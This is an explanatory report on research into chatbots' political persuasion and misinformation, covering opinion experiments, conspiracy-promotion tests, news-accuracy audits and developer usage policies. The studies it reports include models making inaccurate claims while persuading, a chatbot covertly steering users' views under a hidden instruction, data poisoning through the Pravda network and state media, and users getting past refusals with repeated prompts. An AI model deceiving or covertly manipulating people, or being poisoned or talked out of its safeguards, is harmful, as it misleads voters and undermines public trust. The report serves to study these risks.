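The Llama result matters for influence operations because a model of that size can run on a laptop, where no developer can monitor its use. An operator would still need data on which replies persuade people, and the researchers collected theirs from tens of thousands of paid conversations.

Personalisation had very little effect. The researchers gave models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some tests also age, gender, party and ideology, but no method added more than a point. This supports the doubts Simon, Altay and Mercier raised in 2023 about tailored messages. However, they drew mostly on research about one-way messages, and a model in conversation can answer an objection without knowing anything else about the person who raised it.

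The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (beginning with a lot of listening), did worse than giving the model no strategy. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

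### Persuasion and accuracy

A model that persuades people with facts could leave them better informed if the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used another model with web search to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81 per cent as accurate, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

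The evidence suggests that making false claims doesn't make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce more facts runs short of true ones.

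In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows whether a model persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People discussed a British policy question by text with either a model or a human, without being told which.

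| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

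The gap between the models and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The models' replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This suggests that the AI's lead came less from rhetorical skill than from writing quickly and having many facts available. The rules added to that advantage, because nobody could paste in prepared text. The slowed-down version may be a better guide to influence operations, since replies on social media are short. Even so, an operator who can hold a thousand conversations at once, each at the level of a champion debater, can do more than any troll company could by hiring people.

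Whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so being careless about accuracy does little to make a persuader less convincing.

People can easily report a new opinion in a survey without acting on it, so the researchers also measured donations. Each person in a final experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

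*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with models raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no sign of a correlation between the models' effects on opinions and their effects on actions, so how much a model changes people's opinions may not predict how many of them it gets to act.

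### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people had signed up for a conversation and the persuader could start arguing immediately. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

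The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

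The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. To illustrate these effects, the researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a referendum, counting support as a yes and a neutral answer as a no. By that measure, eight weeks of covert argument raised the yes vote by 1 percentage point, and one open conversation raised it by 21.

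The referendum figures exaggerate the contrast with other experiments, because a person who goes from neutral to mildly supportive counts as a whole extra vote. On the original five-point scale the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49. Stretched to a scale of 0 to 100, that is

$$\frac{0.05}{4} \times 100 \approx 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.49}{4} \times 100 \approx 12.$$

Twelve points is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured for AI in 2026. So the two teams agree about open conversations but disagree about how often anything like them happens. The covert effect is also uncertain, since the margin of error on the 1-point referendum result runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

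### Why the covert version did so little

One reason is that many people never saw the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so Velez and colleagues put an economics story and some suggested economic topics on everyone's home page. By the end, 40 per cent of the group still had not seen a mention.

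The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on those it reached was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so missed exposure explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

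A typical covert conversation had only 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and those sentences were an aside in a chat about something else. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. The researchers chose that comparison afterwards, and these people may differ from the rest, so the result is only suggestive.

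An earlier test on the same platform helps separate the effect of hiding the instruction from the effect of how much people discuss the topic. Researchers gave the chatbot a similar hidden instruction, to speak well of social media, and paid people to discuss social media with it. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. Concealment evidently doesn't prevent persuasion when the conversation is about the topic.

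Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to change people's minds more. The third of people whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many of these conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The effects were so small, though, that a modest cumulative effect could have gone undetected.

The covert version did not go entirely unnoticed, as people in that group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but it would also annoy more of them.

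The experiment tests what the owner of a popular chatbot could do. An outside influence operation doesn't control ChatGPT's instructions, so it has to find people on social media and get them talking, which is a different and in some ways harder problem.

### Into and out of conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether models can spread falsehood than basic income, which is a matter of opinion and for which a persuasive case may be honest. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that conversations with a model could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that this effect came mostly from evidence. Belief fell by nearly 12 points when the model gave relevant facts without trying to persuade, and by much less when it had to persuade without facts.

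The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The study had no control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something else.

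| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the model was on average no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. One person who began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour was 99 per cent sure after talking to standard GPT-4o. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, people also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

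In that same experiment, large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, a difference the average does not show. Sixteen per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. Promoting a theory tended to make people think it might have some truth in it, while debunking more often made them stop believing it.

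Debunking had a much bigger advantage over promoting conspiracies when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The model became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies and stayed roughly as effective at debunking them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so and often argued against it. In the rest, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, because true facts can mislead if someone picks the suggestive ones and leaves out the context, and a fact-checker who checks each claim may find little to correct.

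GPT-5.2 behaved this way without the instruction. It mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The other three recent models generally complied. About 41 per cent of Claude's claims in favour of conspiracies were false, compared with 82 per cent of Grok's and 89 per cent of Gemini's. Claude had the largest effect of the three despite having the lowest share of false claims, which fits the earlier finding that lying adds little to persuasion.

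On this evidence, truth has only a small natural advantage in what people privately believe. A developer can make that advantage larger, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out whatever the developer added.

The results were different for what people said they would post. Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rate how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the conspiracy by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about a dubious claim when their name is attached to it. If so, a false belief formed in a private conversation could stay fairly private, which would limit its spread but also make it harder to notice and correct.

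### From the laboratory to an election

These experiments measure what happens once a conversation has started, and researchers usually paid people to start it. Payment wasn't the only reason people kept talking, since in the 2025 study they could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. But they had already chosen to take part in research. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand.

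Outside such studies, few people bring up politics with a language model. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for advice on how to vote in 0.01 per cent. The people who do raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

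A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a campaign got one voter in a hundred into an open conversation and won 21 percentage points among them, as in the basic income experiment. Total support would rise by

$$0.01 \times 21 \approx 0.2 \text{ percentage points,}$$

which could decide only a very close vote. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reaches a similar view by way of cost. That 2025 paper put persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $74 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but judged the traditional methods much easier to expand.

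Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also disappeared. An influence operation would do best in the last few weeks before a vote, when its targets are also hearing from everyone else who wants to persuade them.

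One objection to all this research is that people in experiments say what they think the researcher wants to hear. The 1.9 points that remained after ten months help to answer it, because a change made only out of politeness is unlikely to last that long.

How far a chatbot shifts opinion depends a great deal on the issue. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study of the 2024 presidential race, in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The same researchers moved sceptics by nearly 15 points on a less partisan ballot measure, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Basic income is closer to the ballot measure, and Velez and colleagues picked it because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Local votes and obscure policies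 look more open to this kind of persuasion than presidential elections.

The effect of competing messages is the least studied part of the problem. The closest evidence comes from the end of the conspiracy experiments, where a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first. With the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, the correction cut belief by 19.2 points and left people less convinced than before the experiment. This is encouraging, but the conditions were ideal because participants immediately learned that they had been misled and received a correction of each false claim. People targeted outside an experiment may never hear the other side.

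Warnings have a mixed record. *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reported more success with a short lesson. Talking with an AI that corrects a false belief doesn't seem to provide the same protection, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations built no lasting skill at telling true from false.

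Experiments could also underestimate some dangers. The human and AI persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The operation that copied an Iranian activist's Telegram account started with his contacts' trust and could message them repeatedly. No ethics board would approve an experiment like that, so the operation's effect on his contacts' beliefs is hard to estimate from these numbers.

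## False claims in chatbots' own answers

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue. Chatbots can also mislead people without such instruction, by giving a wrong answer to an honest question. A model may make something up when it has no information, repeat a falsehood from its training text, or rely on an unreliable page from a live search.

### How one question can go wrong

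Chinese state media have promoted a story that eight million people in Taiwan, more than a third of the population, signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, list the story among ten pro-China claims they consider provably false. Someone who hears it might ask a chatbot how many people signed.

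A user might ask a chatbot how many people signed a petition in a recent news story. If the chatbot can't search the web and its training ended before the story appeared, it has no information about the petition. But a number is a likely way to continue a sentence about how many people signed, so unless fine-tuning has made "I don't know" more probable, the reply may contain a precise figure that nobody published. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations.

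If the training text included many state-media articles about the petition, eight million becomes a probable answer, and the model can repeat the falsehood without naming a source. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

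Lin and Blachez documented the third possibility, a bad search result. In Mandarin, Mistral's chatbot Vibe replied that millions had signed the petition, and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In English, it replied that there was no credible evidence of such a petition. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, the Russian state outlet. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, has traced to employees of Chinese state media. But search can also help. When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT about the petition, it replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

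For recent news, bad searches seem to cause most of the errors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories, in six regional services. In 39 per cent of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had not found a relevant page. In another 33 per cent, it had found a page on the same topic with different facts. One question, based on a BBC Hindi article, was what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The article gave 7 per cent, but a chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

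Language models that search the web can still make things up. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Most of these claims merely lacked a citation, but a small fraction were fabricated.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard regularly tests the leading chatbots. In a typical audit, its staff choose ten false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts about each. The first asks neutrally whether the claim is true. The second assumes it is true and asks for details. The third imitates someone who wants to spread the claim, and sometimes includes instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

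| Audit | False claims tested | Share of prompts where chatbots repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Topics in the news | 18% |
| August 2025 | Topics in the news | 35% |
| January 2026 | Topics in the news | More than 28% |
| July 2026, in English | Pro-China claims | 24% |
| July 2026, in Mandarin | Pro-China claims | 33% |

The first two rows come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and the third from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). They don't form a clean trend, because the claims change each time and the July 2026 rates leave out the third kind of prompt. The scores of individual chatbots are also based on few answers. The Decoder reported error rates of 10 per cent for Claude and 16.67 per cent for Gemini in August 2025. With 30 prompts per chatbot, Claude gave three wrong answers and Gemini gave five.

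In the July 2026 audit, ChatGPT had the lowest rate of false information, at 13 per cent of its answers across the two languages, and DeepSeek had the highest, at 40 per cent. Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin. The chatbots also did worse on claims about Taiwan (35 per cent) than on claims about the West (20 per cent), probably because few international outlets report Taiwan's local news, while Chinese state media do. The audit may understate what the best chatbots from the makers of Grok and Gemini can do, because it lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, and the Stanford researchers had tested much newer versions of both five months earlier.

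An error rate is hard to judge without knowing what people would have found otherwise, so NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and to ordinary search engines. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and left it wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The search engines' AI summaries did worse than the links below them, and Bing's failed to debunk the falsehood most of the time.

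Some answers were hard to grade as successes or failures. When asked about a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph might have believed the story.

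### The Pravda network

A propagandist who wants chatbots to repeat a falsehood can try to get it into the text they are trained on or the pages they search. NewsGuard accuses the Pravda network of doing this. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the network as about 150 Moscow-based sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites contain almost no original writing and mostly republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and official statements.

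The network is suspected of targeting chatbots mainly because it does not seem to be aimed at human readers. The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studied the network, warned in February 2025 that it seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than individuals, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The tactic became known as LLM (large language model) grooming. Ridl reports that Viginum also documented a systematic effort to insert links to Pravda sites into Wikipedia articles.

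In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gave a failure rate of 24 per cent on Pravda claims for May, counting prompts that got no response as failures.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

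The 34 citations came almost entirely from questions about obscure claims, such as specific stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable text online that a search returns mostly unreliable pages. On this view, the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches returned nothing better, and users would rarely see such answers because few people ask such narrow questions.

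Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. These differences could explain much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. But the 416 answers in their own study came from only 13 questions, so a few different questions could have changed the result a lot.

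Counting Pravda links also misses falsehoods that a model picked up in training, since those come without a link. At least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not use a Pravda page as evidence. Those answers could reflect training, other websites or invention. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21, whereas nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

The two explanations partly overlap. An invented event has no reliable coverage until somebody debunks it, so anyone who makes up an obscure story creates a data void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. The remaining dispute is whether flooding the web with copies of a claim makes chatbots more likely to repeat it.

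To test whether flooding or data voids better explain why chatbots repeat false claims, researchers could compare claims that appear on three Pravda sites with claims that appear on a hundred, where both sets have equally little reliable coverage. If chatbots repeat the widely copied claims more often, flooding works. If the number of copies makes no difference but a single good fact check stops the repetition, data voids are the better explanation. Asking each question with search switched off would help show whether the model had learned a claim in training.

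Widely copied claims may also be more popular elsewhere, so the cleanest test would be to train two copies of an open-weight model, one with the Pravda articles and one without. This would show only whether planting claims works, and investigators would need the operators' plans to learn what the operators intended.

The evidence doesn't settle the question. A working paper by Wack, cited by NPR, found more inaccurate answers where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones, which fits both explanations. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about them. One correction is evidently not always enough to stop models from repeating a claim, but this doesn't show that anyone had planted the claims for chatbots.

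### State media in training data

Nobody has reported such an experiment for Pravda, but one exists for Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues first searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for phrasing from state-coordinated media. They found it in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language total. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

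They then further trained an open-weight model, Llama 2, on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the training had done nothing, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

Commercial models show the pattern this would predict. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave answers more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the studies on newer models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

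The comparison between countries can't prove the cause, since countries with little press freedom differ in other ways, including what their citizens dare to write online. The Llama experiment makes the training explanation much more convincing. A favourable answer isn't necessarily false. But controlling the domestic press was enough to produce this effect, so governments didn't have to set out to groom chatbots.

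A company's home country matters less than might be expected. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, especially in the simplified Chinese script used on the mainland, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. The model from the French company Mistral didn't favour Macron more than the others did.

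Chang and colleagues also told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how much to favour each leader and then measured their agreement with false statements. The more a model was told to favour a leader, the more it agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. Agreement with hostile falsehoods changed less. Because the models were instructed to favour leaders, this is only indirect evidence about models that favour them as a result of training. DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning contained a reminder to avoid commenting on China's domestic policies, which suggests that some of its bias comes from rules its developer added.

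### Error rates on news and voting

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest international test of chatbots on news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU was still quoting the results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

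Two later tests dealt with American elections. In one, described in the Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, some of them about elections. In the other, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put common Google searches about 63 close races to seven chatbots and search tools. Gardner (2026) published interim results in October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

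| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | A sourcing problem | 31% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | A major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Stanford, February 2026 | A wrong choice on a multiple-choice question | 12% |
| The Star, May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | 36% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | A wrong or outdated fact about how to vote | 13.9% |
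| IFPG, October 2026 | An error about voting that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Much of the variation comes from what each test counts. The Star also reports that 90 per cent of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", which counts both wrong dates and citations of state media. The EBU's 45 per cent also includes more than false statements. The EBU found significant issues in 76 per cent of Gemini's answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Stanford's figure is low partly because multiple-choice questions are easier. When the researchers asked for free responses, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 per cent.

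Chatbots have improved somewhat on the BBC's own questions, with the share of answers that had a significant issue falling from 51 per cent in its earlier study to 37 per cent in the 2025 one. But they were less accurate in Hindi in the Stanford test, where they got 79 per cent of questions right, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other five services.

Chatbots did much worse when the Stanford researchers put a false detail in the question. GPT-5 answered only 19 per cent of these questions correctly, and Grok 4 answered 70 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 per cent of the false details but answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly, so it sometimes noticed the false detail and still got the answer wrong. People who have heard a rumour often ask this kind of question, so a score on questions without false details probably overstates how reliable a chatbot is for them.

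In the IFPG test, results varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, an error that could keep someone from voting. Yet Claude had performed best in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. Skill at rejecting dubious stories evidently does little to predict skill at finding the right deadline.

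McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable. That is a reasonable reply, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the comparison. Microsoft didn't dispute the method and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

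### What developers do about it

Developers can try to control which sources a model learns from and cites. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data, and that Vibe relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones. Vibe still cited Xinhua for the petition, and it repeated false claims in 38 per cent of its answers across the two languages. Blocking Xinhua is difficult because a chatbot would lose the agency's accurate news, of which there is a lot, along with its propaganda.

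Some of the best sources also restrict AI companies' access to their sites. The BBC does so, and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its material without permission. In the Stanford test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. A chatbot whose developer respects publishers' restrictions may have to rely on weaker sources.

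In October 2026, the chatbots in the IFPG test began citing social media much less often. They then cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. This change may keep out some rumours, but it gives more weight to what candidates want voters to hear.

Companies also fix individual answers. Bing no longer produces AI summaries for the failed searches that NPR shared with Microsoft, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. These fixes help the next person who asks the same thing, but they can also improve a chatbot's results on old test questions without making it more reliable on new ones.

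Citations let readers check an answer, and Perplexity told NewsGuard that readers should do so. Checking takes time, though, and the cited pages may not support the answer, as was the case for many claims in Google's summaries. A citation can also lend credibility to a bad source. Of the 30 answers in which chatbots cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

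Developers can send people with voting questions to an official source. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI had ChatGPT direct people who asked about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of state election officials. Such links are a sensible safeguard against outdated deadlines, but they only help people who follow them and can read the page. In IFPG's Spanish-language tests, just 15 per cent of the citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish.

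A chatbot can also decline to answer, which prevents errors but withholds correct information too. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of NewsGuard's prompts that chatbots declined fell from 31 per cent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard called this a key reason for the rise in false answers. If we count only the prompts that chatbots answered in 2024, the error rate was

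$$\frac{18}{100-31} \approx 26\%.$$

If the chatbots had answered every question that year with the same accuracy, their rate of false answers would have been about 26 per cent. It reached 35 per cent in 2025, so either the declined questions were harder or the answers got worse for some other reason. NewsGuard's tests also changed, and chatbots had gained access to web search, which Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes as a source of both better answers and more falsehoods. The share of prompts that got a good answer, with neither a falsehood nor a refusal, also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent.

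Refusals can also be easy to get around. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races, all of them declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often included a claim to be in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates for a liberal voter and for a conservative one. Grok replied that it "can't and won't" tell the user whom to vote for before supplying a list. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

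Refusals also affect some users more than others. In the IFPG test, 32 per cent of the voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

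## Usage rules and refusals

Developers also use refusals to stop people who plan to deceive others. They publish usage policies that list what users may not do, and try to get their models to refuse requests that break those policies.

### What the policies forbid

The current policies differ most on honest campaigning. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is mostly about deception. Its current version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has five rules on misleading activity, four of which apply only when the user acts "in order to deceive".

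| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive political content | Bans election interference and demobilisation | Bans "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" | Bans misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes", if meant to deceive |
| Impersonation | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Bans it if it misleads; allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction | Bans it "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" |
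| Coordinated fake accounts | Bans fake comments, testimonials and voter letters | Bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held" | Has no specific rule, but bans passing off AI content as human work to deceive |
| Honest campaigning | Bans campaign messages at scale | Allows it | Has no rule against it |

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaigning, which it defines as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to summarise polls, write internal memos, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT for mass emails, social media posts or messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. The company was already concerned about bulk posting in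 February 2021, when it made clear that developers could not use its models to build tweet generators.

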